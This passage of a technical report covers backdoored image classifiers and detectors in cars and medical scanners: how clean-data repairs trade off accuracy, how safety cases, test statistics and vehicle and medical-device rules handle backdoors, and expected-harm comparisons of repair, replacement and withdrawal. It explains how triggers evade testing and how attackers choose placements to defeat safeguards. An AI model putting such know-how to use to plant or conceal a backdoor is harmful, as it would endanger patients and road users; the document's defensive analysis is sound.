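In nearly all of these tests, the clean set comes from the same collection as the training data, but a hospital or carmaker may have to use images from another source if those are the only ones it can vouch for. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, kept the clean set at 5% of the training data and varied its source. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent after they repaired a CIFAR-10 model that had a patch backdoor.

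| Source of the clean set | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original data | 89.0 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Same source, brightness changed | 86.9 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| Computer-generated | 88.4 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Similar photographs from ImageNet | 82.7 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

The attack success rate stayed below 4% in every case, so all the clean sets were good enough to suppress this backdoor. But fine-tuning on photographs from another collection left clean accuracy 12 points lower than fine-tuning on data from the original one, even though the classes were the same. With ANP the difference was only six points, presumably because it deletes neurons without retraining the rest of the network.

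Fine-tuning often failed against a blended trigger when the model had already trained on the clean images, and it did better with new ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values, which fits the explanation behind D3. This larger change also makes the model lose some of what it learned for its normal task.

Their remedy, Guided Input Calibration, adjusts the clean images before the repair. For each image x with label y, it searches for a small change ε that minimises

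L( f(x + ε), y )

where f is the suspect model and no pixel value may change by more than 0.1. The model then finds the image easier to recognise, and its internal description moves closer to those of the training images. With the ImageNet photographs, this raised clean accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. In a test on German traffic signs, FT-SAM with computer-generated signs left a clean accuracy of 90.1%, and calibration raised it to 96.6%.

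The suspect model guides the search, which is slightly worrying. For an image from the target class, the easiest way to raise the model's confidence might be to draw something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues limited the size of the change for this reason and report no sign of triggers in the adjusted images. The ASR rose in some tests, but usually by less than one percentage point.

The changes in brightness are a mild version of what happens when a carmaker fits a new camera or sells the car in a country with darker winters. The ImageNet photographs are more like scans borrowed from another hospital, with a different scanner and different patients. The comparison is rough because the study didn't use real scanners or cameras, but it suggests that borrowed images could do more damage than the repair normally would.

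Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on images like the original training data. A hospital that has replaced its scanner needs the model to work on scans from the new one. It should collect its clean set where the model will be used and test the repaired model there too, even though scans from the old scanner would match the training data better.

Patient groups are harder to check because they don't correspond to the model's classes. Suppose children account for 5% of the pneumonia scans in the test set, and the clean set contains only adults. If the repair makes the model miss an extra 40% of children's pneumonias, accuracy on the "pneumonia" class falls by only two points, so the worst-class loss would look acceptable. Song and colleagues leave groups within a class to future work.

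### What the common tests leave out

BackdoorBench and the experiments of Abad, Song and their colleagues all test classification of single still images, and none of the images are medical. Abad and colleagues included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, partly because medical images are also often greyscale, but the digits otherwise have little in common with X-rays.

A car's vision model needs to detect objects as well as name them. A backdoor in a detector can make an object vanish, invent one or change its class, and a single ASR doesn't distinguish between these. Abbasi and colleagues report that many defences designed for classifiers perform worse or fail on detectors. They recommend measuring missed and invented objects in each class, with physical triggers, partly hidden objects and varied lighting.

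Defences for detectors are still at an early stage. *ODPure* (2026) cleans a detector's input, based on the idea that different kinds of image corruption weaken a real object about equally, while a trigger is very sensitive to some kinds and not to others. The paper describes the method as the first defence of this type, although Abbasi and colleagues mention earlier work that fills in suspicious regions before detection.

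The common tests also don't include closed-loop driving, where the car's movements change what its camera sees next. They measure accuracy on separate images, which doesn't distinguish a repaired detector that misses a pedestrian in a single frame from one that consistently finds pedestrians ten frames later than it did before the repair. The single miss may do no harm, but the delay means that a car at 50 kilometres an hour, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, travels another 4.6 metres before it can react.

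A defence that works on CT scans in principle may still be too slow or need too much memory for a hospital's computers. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, while a CT scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels has about 79 million. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, some defences ran for more than ten hours on ImageNet without finishing, and others failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory.

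Rare diseases are probably the hardest case. If one scan in 2,000 shows a certain disease, a clean set of 1,000 randomly chosen scans has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The hospital would then have no examples to use in the repair to preserve the model's accuracy on that disease, and none to test it with afterwards. Even 10,000 scans would include only about five cases, so a single extra miss would change the measured accuracy for that disease by 20 points. To check whether the repair has reduced that accuracy, the hospital would have to gather cases deliberately, perhaps from several other hospitals, and those scans would come from different scanners and patients.

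## What safety assurance requires of a backdoored or repaired model

A carmaker or hospital that has repaired and tested a model still has to decide whether to put it back into use, and often has to persuade a regulator too. Engineers in safety-critical industries such as rail, aviation and nuclear power have long based such decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) adapted safety cases to trained models in a method called AMLAS. Their worked example is a stop-sign detector, which makes it easy to see where a backdoor would invalidate the argument.

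### Where a backdoor breaks the argument

Under AMLAS, the car's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs would be acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and then work out what the detector has to achieve. In the example, it must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path. It may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues turn these requirements into a minimum test score, a mean average precision of 0.90, which the detector must also reach in rain, fog and glare, and when half the sign is hidden.

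A backdoored detector could meet the 95% requirement. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss a sign five times in a row only about three times in ten million. But a backdoored detector may miss a sign in every frame if the sign has the trigger sticker on it. If one stop sign in 1,000 had such a sticker and the detector missed those signs in every frame, the car would drive through those junctions without stopping, yet the average detection rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

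The table goes through the six stages of AMLAS.

| Stage | What the developers argue | What a backdoor undermines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | They have described the car, the roads and the detector's job correctly | The description may leave out a person who tampers with signs |
| 2. Requirements | The test score reflects what the car needs | An average over frames hides a sign that fails in all of them |
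| 3. Data | The images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Poisoned images can meet all four criteria |
| 4. Training | The network, starting weights and settings are suitable | The starting weights may already have a backdoor |
| 5. Verification | The detector passes independent tests | The tests do not contain the trigger |
| 6. Deployment | The detector works on the car's hardware, and monitoring catches problems | Compression can activate a backdoor, and a confident wrong answer raises no alarm |

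A backdoor weakens trust in the data most. The images should be relevant, resembling what the car's camera will see, and accurate, with correct labels and outlines. The dataset should also be balanced, with enough examples of each class, and complete, covering all the important conditions. A dataset containing pictures from a clean-label attack can meet all of these criteria, and the stickers in those pictures even help it meet its requirement for partly hidden signs. None of the five data requirements in the example concerns who supplied the images or whether anyone altered them.

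False labels are only slightly easier to find. If 250 of 50,000 images have a trigger and a false label, a team that checks 200 images at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

In the example, the developers also save time by starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck, which they justify by the similarity of the driving scenes. If the truck's network has a backdoor, the new detector may inherit part of it, as the Swedish sign reader did in the original stop-sign experiments.

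Paterson and colleagues recommend that people independent of the developers run the final tests and look for difficult cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This stops the developers from tuning the model to the test, but the testers still don't know the trigger. A mathematical proof can also miss the trigger. With a tool called DeepCert, a team can prove that fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer for any image in the test set, but the proof does not cover triggers such as stickers. Such methods also can't yet handle networks as large as many of those in industrial use.

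After release, AMLAS relies on monitoring, which can reveal unforeseen hazards. During the deployment of a prostate-cancer system, for example, engineers learned that it could give the right diagnosis but mark too little of the tissue. When a backdoor trigger makes a model misread a stop sign, the error is harder to notice, because the monitor receives only a confident reading of a speed-limit sign.

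### A safety case for the repaired sign reader

Suppose the carmaker has found the yellow-square backdoor, repaired the sign reader and wants to use it again. "The model is safe" is too vague a claim to support. A usable claim names the place and the outcome: on roads where the car's map lists the stop signs, the car with the repaired reader stops at them as reliably as a careful human driver. The carmaker could support it like this:

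| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The reader handles ordinary signs as well as before | Accuracy for each kind of sign, on images that played no part in the repair | Few test images of rare signs |
| The known trigger no longer works | Printed yellow squares, photographed with the car's camera | A different pattern may activate what is left of the backdoor |
| The model has no other backdoor | A trigger search in every class, on the compressed version | The search covers only some types of trigger |
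| The backdoor will not return | The carmaker has found the poisoned images and removed them | The attacker may have used another route as well |
| The car stops even if the reader is wrong | Track tests in which engineers force the reader to answer "speed limit" | The map may be out of date |

Most of this evidence concerns the model, and more testing of the same kind would not remove the doubts. The track tests don't depend on the model. Engineers force the wrong answer at every stop sign to simulate a backdoor that always works, then count how often the car stops anyway. They don't need to know the trigger to do this.

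The carmaker also has to state which of these arguments the claim depends on. The doubt about other triggers is serious if the car is safe only when the repair has worked, but matters much less if the map check is enough by itself.

All the evidence must apply to the version of the model running in the cars. A repair changes the weights, so test results from before the repair are no longer valid. In the AMLAS example, the team repeats its verification on the car's hardware after compressing the model. Paterson and colleagues also apply the deployment stage to every later update.

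### Three divided by the number of tests

If a model fails on each input with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a repaired sign reader reads 3,000 signs without an error, the carmaker can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the carmaker would need about three million signs without an error.

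The tests have to be independent. If 3,000 frames show only 30 signs, they are closer to 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. The carmaker also has to choose the final version before it runs the tests. Suppose it makes 20 repaired versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and their errors are unrelated. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass them all by luck.

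The bound also assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker breaks this assumption. If none of the 3,000 signs had a sticker, a model could read them all correctly and still misread 95% of stickered signs. Testing on a random sample of signs from real roads does not solve the problem, because the attacker can put up the first sticker the day after the tests, and drivers at the junction the attacker chose would then face a 95% failure rate.

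Tests that include the trigger have a milder form of this problem. The carmaker could put yellow squares at random positions on 3,000 signs. If the sign reader gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for yellow squares at random positions. But if the backdoor still works at one position in 5,000, the tests have a 55% chance of missing it, while an attacker with a copy of the model can try positions until one works. The result also doesn't cover the flower or bomb triggers.

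### Claims that the evidence can support

The carmaker can still claim that a named trigger no longer works under stated conditions. For example, the claim might cover yellow squares 5 to 15 centimetres wide, placed anywhere on the sign and viewed from 10 to 80 metres away in daylight. To support it, the carmaker should search for the worst positions as well as test random ones. A claim this narrow is easy to check, and readers can see that it leaves out night driving.

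An owner may also be able to limit who can introduce a trigger. In a clinic, the scanner can attach a digital signature to each image, and the diagnostic system can reject any image whose signature does not match. Someone with access to the archive then can't add a white square unnoticed. In its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter what passes over it. It also warns against relying on ordinary checksums, which detect accidental errors but not deliberate changes. Signatures don't help if the trigger is in the scanner's original image, for instance as an object on the patient's skin. A carmaker has no equivalent way to limit who introduces a trigger, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

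Claims about safeguards also have to allow for the attacker's choices. Suppose the map omits 2% of stop signs and the vision model misreads 95% of signs with stickers. If stickers appeared at random junctions, both would fail at 1.9% of those junctions. But an attacker can look for a junction where the map omits the sign, perhaps at roadworks, and there the failure rate is 95% again. The carmaker can claim protection only where the map lists the sign, and elsewhere has to switch the function off or rely on the driver.

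### Vehicle standards between safety and security

A backdoor arises from a security problem and affects safety, so a carmaker's safety and security teams could each expect the other to deal with it. The standards also treat safety and security separately.

| Document | What it covers | How it applies to a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | The hardware and code may work as designed while the model obeys a trigger |
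| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, from limited performance or foreseeable misuse | It excludes cybersecurity threats, but its methods suit triggers that occur naturally, such as mud |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | It deals with training data and robustness, and is the closest match on the safety side |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Engineers can analyse poisoning as a threat |
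| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity and of the manufacturer's system for managing it | The manufacturer has to manage risks from suppliers and watch for attacks |
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval of the manufacturer's system for software updates | It governs how a repaired model reaches the cars |

The ISO documents are voluntary standards, but the UN regulations are law in the countries that apply them. In the EU, the regulations have been mandatory for all new cars since July 2024. The United States has not adopted them.

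Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the driving situation occurs (exposure), and how easily someone could keep control. The ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. Misreading a stop sign could kill someone and may be hard to control. If the engineers define the situation as approaching a stop sign, which is common, the hazard gets a D. If they define it as approaching a stop sign with a yellow square, which is very rare, it gets only an A, or QM if a driver could normally intervene. The broader definition is better because the attacker decides how often the yellow square appears.

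A QM rating can mean that nobody examines a component's effect on safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, using the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible, but their ISO 21448 analysis of the same system found that an AI perception error could lead to severe injuries. Although they were not considering attackers, a supplier's QM-rated vision model would be a convenient place for a backdoor.

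Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose that carmakers analyse safety and security together. They rate poisoned training data as a high risk, partly because they consider it easy to insert, and acknowledge that their ratings rest on their own judgement. But NIST judged poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world. The paper's detailed analysis leaves out the training and update pipeline because, the three researchers say, the weaknesses of neural networks don't directly affect it. This is a serious omission for backdoors, since most would enter through that pipeline.

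### Approving the update and recalling the cars

Before sending out a repaired model, a manufacturer under UN Regulation 156 has to work out whether the update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the approval authority may have to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer also has to protect updates from tampering, but a digital signature confirms only who sent the file, so a backdoored model will still have a valid signature if an attacker has deceived the manufacturer.

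The regulation also requires that a car be able to return to the previous version, or to a safe state, if an update fails. If the update was meant to repair a backdoor, the safe state is the better choice, because the previous version still has the backdoor. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer has to monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It then has to inform owners and provide a free remedy, which can be a software update, as in some of Waymo's recalls. The defect doesn't need to have caused a crash. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

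A flag from a trigger search would probably not count as a defect by itself, because many flagged models may be clean. If a printed sticker repeatedly makes the car misread stop signs, the manufacturer would find it much harder to deny a defect, even if nobody planted the weakness. In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 requires manufacturers to inform the authorities immediately when their vehicles present a serious risk, and to correct or recall vehicles that do not conform.

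### Medical devices and risks without a probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, and keeps reviewing them once the device is in use. A backdoor fits awkwardly into this process because nobody can say how likely an attacker is to use it.

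In its final guidance of February 2026, the FDA states that manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data or models. It recommends a safety assessment under ISO 14971 and a separate security assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. Manufacturers should expect exploitability to increase over the device's life. This seems right for a backdoor, because methods for finding and altering triggers keep improving while the weights stay the same.

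Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, unlike the guidance. It applies to new submissions for devices that can connect to the internet and whose software could be vulnerable, and the FDA counts even a USB port as a possible connection. Manufacturers must plan how to handle vulnerabilities after sale. They must supply patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible when a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks. They must also provide a list of software components, but that list could include a pretrained model without showing who trained it or on what data.

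The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would fill part of that gap. Manufacturers would explain how they obtained any pretrained model and identify the dataset used to train it. They would also keep test data away from the developers and generally collect it at different sites from the development data. Using separate sites is good practice, but it makes a trigger from one hospital's archive even less likely to appear in the tests. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the draft also names data poisoning as a threat.

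The FDA put the draft on the lower-priority list of guidance it hoped to finalise in fiscal 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, so manufacturers were probably still working with a draft in December 2026.

### Thirty days to warn, sixty days to fix

The FDA issued separate guidance in 2016 for devices already in use. The manufacturer weighs the exploitability of a vulnerability against the severity of the harm and decides whether the risk to patients is controlled or uncontrolled. If it has no data on likelihood, it may set the probability to one, although the FDA prefers a scoring system. A backdoor that hides pneumonia could kill a patient, so that risk would be hard to call controlled unless a radiologist reads every scan independently.

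Manufacturers normally have to report an uncontrolled risk to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this duty if there are no known deaths or serious injuries from the vulnerability, the manufacturer belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats, and the manufacturer meets two deadlines. Within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, it has to warn customers, recommend interim protection and plan a fix. Within 60 days, it has to distribute a validated fix.

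For the pneumonia detector, the warning could ask hospitals to have radiologists record their own finding before they see the model's answer. The repair might take only minutes of computing, but the manufacturer would then have to collect and label enough scans to check whether the model had become worse at detecting rare diseases, and sixty days is not long for that. In some circumstances, the FDA accepts a protective measure as the long-term solution if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Such a measure should not create more risk than the original vulnerability, and a manufacturer would do well to hold a repair that lowers accuracy in some classes to the same standard.

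In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer without a patch tells hospitals to disconnect the device from the network until a patch is ready. Disconnecting a backdoored diagnostic model would not be enough if staff still load scans from the archive by hand, because the scans may contain the trigger.

Medical device manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These duties help only if somebody suspects that the model was at fault.

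### Whether a repair needs a new review

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree on certain changes with the FDA before making them. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what effects they may have. Changes to a device that went through the FDA's full approval process generally need a supplementary application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change consistent with the plan doesn't need one, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

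Few existing plans are likely to mention backdoors. A plan that allows retraining the same network on new scans might cover fine-tuning on a clean set. It would probably not cover deleting neurons or training on scans with the recovered trigger added and the labels corrected.

The tests in the plan may be a bigger problem. If they measure only accuracy on ordinary scans, the backdoored model would pass, and so would a repaired model that still has the backdoor. A manufacturer writing a plan now could include a repair procedure with a trigger search, a limit on accuracy loss in any single class, and tests at several hospitals. The FDA would then review the procedure before anyone needed it.

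Without a suitable plan, whether the FDA needs to review a repair depends on how much it changes the device. The FDA does not normally review routine security patches, but a significant design change requires a new submission. A repair that alters the weights can change the diagnosis for patients whose scans have no trigger, so a manufacturer would struggle to present it as routine.

The FDA's 2026 guidance fits backdoors badly because it lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same. New weights can meet these conditions even when they introduce a backdoor. For such changes, manufacturers can submit less security documentation, but they must still describe any critical vulnerabilities that remain and any uncontrolled risks they have fixed since the last authorisation. The FDA also considers known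 security concerns whatever the type of change, so a manufacturer that knows about a backdoor can't avoid addressing it by describing the repair as an ordinary improvement to the algorithm.

### European rules for devices and AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis normally needs certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. The manufacturer generally needs that body's approval before releasing a repair that could affect the certified device's safety or performance.

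Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report corrective action on devices already in use, normally before they begin it. A patch that removes a dangerous backdoor would probably count as corrective action.

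Article 15 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to naming backdoors. High-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") or on pretrained components ("model poisoning"). The words "where appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the article sets no maximum attack success rate (ASR) for a repaired model.

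The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, Article 15 did not bind the manufacturer of a diagnostic device on that basis in December 2026. A manufacturer planning a product for 2028 should still prepare for it, because records of where the training data came from are hard to reconstruct later.

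The AI Act treats cars differently, leaving them to vehicle-approval law. When the Commission writes new rules on AI under that law, it has to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account. The Act therefore regulates autonomous driving only indirectly, although Pavlitska and colleagues give it as an example of the high-risk uses that the Act regulates.

### Replacement or repair

Some would say a model known to have had a backdoor can never be assured, and its owner must replace it. Others would accept a repaired model for restricted use, with other safeguards around it. The FDA leaves room for both positions. It wants manufacturers to design out vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting, but for devices already on the market it accepts other protective measures if a design change cannot fully remove the vulnerability.

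Strong evidence supports replacing a backdoored model instead of repairing it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find every backdoor, and many repaired models regain their backdoors after training on a few poisoned images. A known backdoor also shows that somebody had access to the model or its data and may have planted others. If the supplier is the suspect, the owner can no longer rely on the supplier's training records, which make up much of a safety case.

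Nobody can prove that either a repaired model or a new one is clean, so the lack of proof is not in itself a reason to replace the model. However, a new model is less likely to have had a backdoor in the first place. Suppose 1% of new models have a backdoor, and a repair method removes nine backdoors out of ten. The repaired model is then ten times as likely as a new one to have a working backdoor. To match replacement, the repair could fail no more than 1% of the time. To show that it meets this limit, the owner would need about 300 independent trials on comparable backdoored models without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Even those trials would test the repair only against attacks that researchers already know.

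This advantage disappears if the new model comes from the same poisoned archive or the same base network as the old one. The owner therefore has to find out how the backdoor got in before ordering a replacement, and until then the 1% figure is not justified.

To find out whether the repair or the safeguards make the system safe, an owner can assume that the repair has failed completely and the ASR is still 100%. If the restricted system would still be acceptable, the repair reduces a risk that the safeguards already control. Otherwise, the safety case depends on the repair, and the owner can't demonstrate that it worked.

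A sign reader that can never overrule a stop sign on the map passes this test, at least for mapped signs. A pedestrian detector fails unless another sensor can find the pedestrian and make the car brake. In a clinic, a pneumonia model could pass if it only suggests a second look after the radiologist has recorded a finding, because a false "normal" then leaves the radiologist's own reading unchanged. A model fails if it clears scans that nobody else reads. Those who insist on replacement are right about systems that fail, and the owner should withdraw the model until the replacement is ready.

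The case for repair is stronger when investigators have found the poisoned images. The owner then knows which images to remove, and also knows the real trigger and can unlearn it directly. In most of the retraining experiments, this kind of repair lasted much longer than others. But finding these images doesn't rule out a second backdoor, so the safeguards have to stay.

An owner may need both a repaired model and a new one. Training and approving a new model can take months, and restricted use of the repaired model may meanwhile be safer than using the unrepaired one or no model at all. The safety case for this period should have an expiry date, so that the temporary measure does not become permanent by neglect. It should also list the findings that would end that use early, such as a second trigger or another poisoned batch from the same supplier.

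## Expected consequences of failure, repair and withdrawal

An owner who cannot prove a model clean still has to leave it on, repair it or switch it off, and any of these may harm somebody. A rough estimate of the harm from a backdoor multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = n · ASR · u · h

The expected harm in a given period is n × ASR × u × h, where n is the number of triggered inputs, ASR is the attack success rate that remains after any repair, u is the chance that nothing else catches the error, and h is the average harm of an uncaught error. Suppose 1,000 cars a day pass a stickered stop sign and the ASR is 95%. If other safeguards catch nine errors in ten, and one uncaught error in 500 causes a crash, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.19 crashes a day, or about one every five days.

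Researchers have often measured the ASR, though mostly with known triggers on stored images. There is some evidence about u. For example, in a small chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false AI results raised the radiologists' miss rate by about 30 percentage points. The track tests described earlier would measure u for a car. Crash records and studies of late treatment give a rough idea of h. The value of n is a guess, because there are no known attacks to count.

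Because n is so uncertain, the result is more useful for comparing options, and for finding which guess would have to change for another option to become better, than as a forecast.

### Why the average misleads

Multiplying the four averages is correct only if the factors are unrelated, and an attacker can make them related. In the earlier example, the map omits 2% of stop signs, so u averages 0.02. An attacker who puts stickers only on the signs the map omits raises u to 1, which makes the estimate 50 times too low. Choosing a junction with fast cross traffic also raises h.

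A prank in San Francisco shows how much the choice of time and place matters, even without a backdoor or tampering. Fifty people simultaneously ordered Waymo driverless taxis to the same dead-end street. The congestion led the company to disable rides until the next morning, according to Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*.

The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a dangerous misreading. If the cars fail independently, the fleet has about one failure a day and practically never has 20. If they all run the same model and fail under the same condition, the average is still one a day, but there could be 999 days with no failures and one day with 1,000. The standard deviation of daily failures rises from 1 to about 32. A company's remote staff can deal with one stranded car, but probably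 not with 1,000 on the same day.

Ordinary events can cause this kind of correlated failure. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) describes a Waymo car, photographed during a power cut in December 2025, that could not detect the traffic lights. Every car in the affected area would have met dark lights at the same time. A trigger such as a backpack or a muddy lens could activate a backdoor all over a city, whereas a sticker affects only the cars that pass it.

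In medicine, failures would be spread over many sites and a long period. Abtahi estimates that a backdoor in a model that passes validation would go unnoticed for 6 to 24 months. In one hypothetical scenario, a radiology model used across a hospital network misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and researchers find the cause only years later, when they review the outcomes.

### Ten altered stop signs

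Suppose an attacker puts stickers on ten stop signs, and 100 cars with the backdoored sign reader pass each one every day. At an attack success rate of 95%, the cars misread a stop sign 950 times a day. The carmaker has a repair that almost eliminates the backdoor but lowers accuracy on one class of sign by 29 percentage points, as I-BAU did in tests by Song and colleagues. If the fleet encounters that class 5,000 times a day, the repair adds 1,450 errors a day.

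By this count, the repair does more harm than the attack. The harm could be even greater, because the worst-hit fifth of classes lost 11 points on average in that test. If every class came up 5,000 times a day, those classes would add about 4,700 errors a day, not counting any gains in other classes. But if the damaged class is a rare sign that the fleet sees 50 times a day, the 29-point loss adds only about 15 errors a day.

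The count also treats all errors as equally dangerous. The table adds a case in which a map lists 98% of signs of both kinds and catches every misreading of a sign it lists.

| Assumption | Uncaught errors a day, no repair | Uncaught errors a day, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No map check | 950 | 1,450 |
| Map check, stickers on random signs | 19 | 29 |
| Map check, stickers only on signs the map omits | 950 | 29 |

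If one uncaught error in 1,000 causes a crash at an ordinary junction, and one in 100 does at the junctions the attacker has picked, then in the last row the attack would cause 9.5 crashes a day and the repair would cause about one a month.

The repair's errors occur every day, while the attack may never happen, so the repair's advantage is smaller than it looks. Nine crashes a day would also attract attention quickly, and somebody would take the stickers down. On these numbers, the repair prevents about as many crashes as it causes if the carmaker expects about one day of attack a year (0.029 / 9.5 is about 1 in 330). If it expects one day in ten years, the repair causes more crashes than it prevents.

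The carmaker has better options than either of these. It could try another repair method, such as Fine-Pruning, which lost only 10.7 points on its worst class in the same tests. At the same traffic, that would be about 540 errors a day. It could also add the missing signs to the map, or switch off the function on roads where the map is incomplete, which reduces u for both kinds of error.

### A hidden cancer and a delayed bleed

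Suppose a hospital network screens 100,000 women a year for breast cancer and 600 of them have it. A radiologist reads every mammogram with the help of a model. The model has a backdoor that hides cancer, and the trigger is present in the scans of 20 of the 600. At an ASR of 95%, the model marks 19 of those 20 women as normal. If a false "normal" makes a radiologist 30 percentage points more likely to miss an abnormality, as it did with the chest X-rays, the backdoor causes 5.7 extra missed cancers a year.

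Hanna, King and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, combined the results of 34 studies and found that each four-week delay in cancer surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death (8% for breast cancer). If 10% of patients would die after prompt treatment, a two-week delay adds about 0.4 percentage points to the death rate, or roughly 2.3 deaths among 580 patients. A missed cancer may go untreated for a year or more, which is too long to extrapolate safely from those figures, so the example assumes that missing it adds ten percentage points.

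We also assume that a successful repair lowers the ASR to 5% but makes the model miss another 2% of all cancers, and that a failed repair causes the same additional misses but leaves the ASR at 95%. Without the model, we assume radiologists miss 18 cancers that they would have found with its help. If they record their own finding before seeing the model's answer, we assume a false "normal" raises their miss rate by only 5 percentage points. The table compares an attack on 20 scans with one on 100.

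| Choice | Extra missed cancers, 20 scans | Extra deaths, 20 scans | Extra missed cancers, 100 scans | Extra deaths, 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | 5.7 | 0.6 | 28.5 | 2.9 |
| Leave it on, radiologist reads first | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Repair, successful | 3.9 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Repair, failed | 9.3 | 0.9 | 32.1 | 3.2 |
| Suspend, no extra wait | 18 | 1.8 | 18 | 1.8 |
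| Suspend, two-week wait for results | 18 | 4.1 | 18 | 4.1 |

Suspending the model is the worst choice if the attack is small. It becomes better than leaving the model on once about 63 of the 600 cancers have the trigger, or about 144 if suspension adds two weeks to the wait. Having the radiologist read first does at least as well as a successful repair in both cases, and does not depend on a repair working. That advantage could disappear if the extra reading time lengthens waits.

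All of this assumes that a radiologist reads every scan. If the model clears scans that nobody else reads, u is 1 and the larger attack causes 95 missed cancers instead of 28.5.

A repair can also lead to unnecessary procedures. If it raises the false-alarm rate by one percentage point among the 99,400 healthy women, the model flags about 990 more of them. If one flag in 20 ends in a biopsy, that makes about 50 unnecessary biopsies a year. In the smaller attack, the repair prevents 1.8 missed cancers, so it leads to about 28 unnecessary biopsies for each missed cancer it prevents. Many patients would probably accept that, but whether it is worthwhile is a value judgement that accuracy scores can't settle. A backdoor that makes healthy scans look cancerous would usually do less harm than one that hides cancer, because further tests can correct the error.

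Brain haemorrhages are different because a delay of hours matters. In the earlier triage example, a hidden bleed waited nearly five hours at the back of the queue, while suspending triage made every urgent scan wait two and a half hours on average. If one bleed in 100 has the trigger, leaving triage on causes about 5 hours of waiting in total across those 100 bleeds, and suspending it causes 250. The totals are equal only when half of all bleeds have the trigger. Some hours of waiting do more harm than others, though, and a patient who waits five may be past help.

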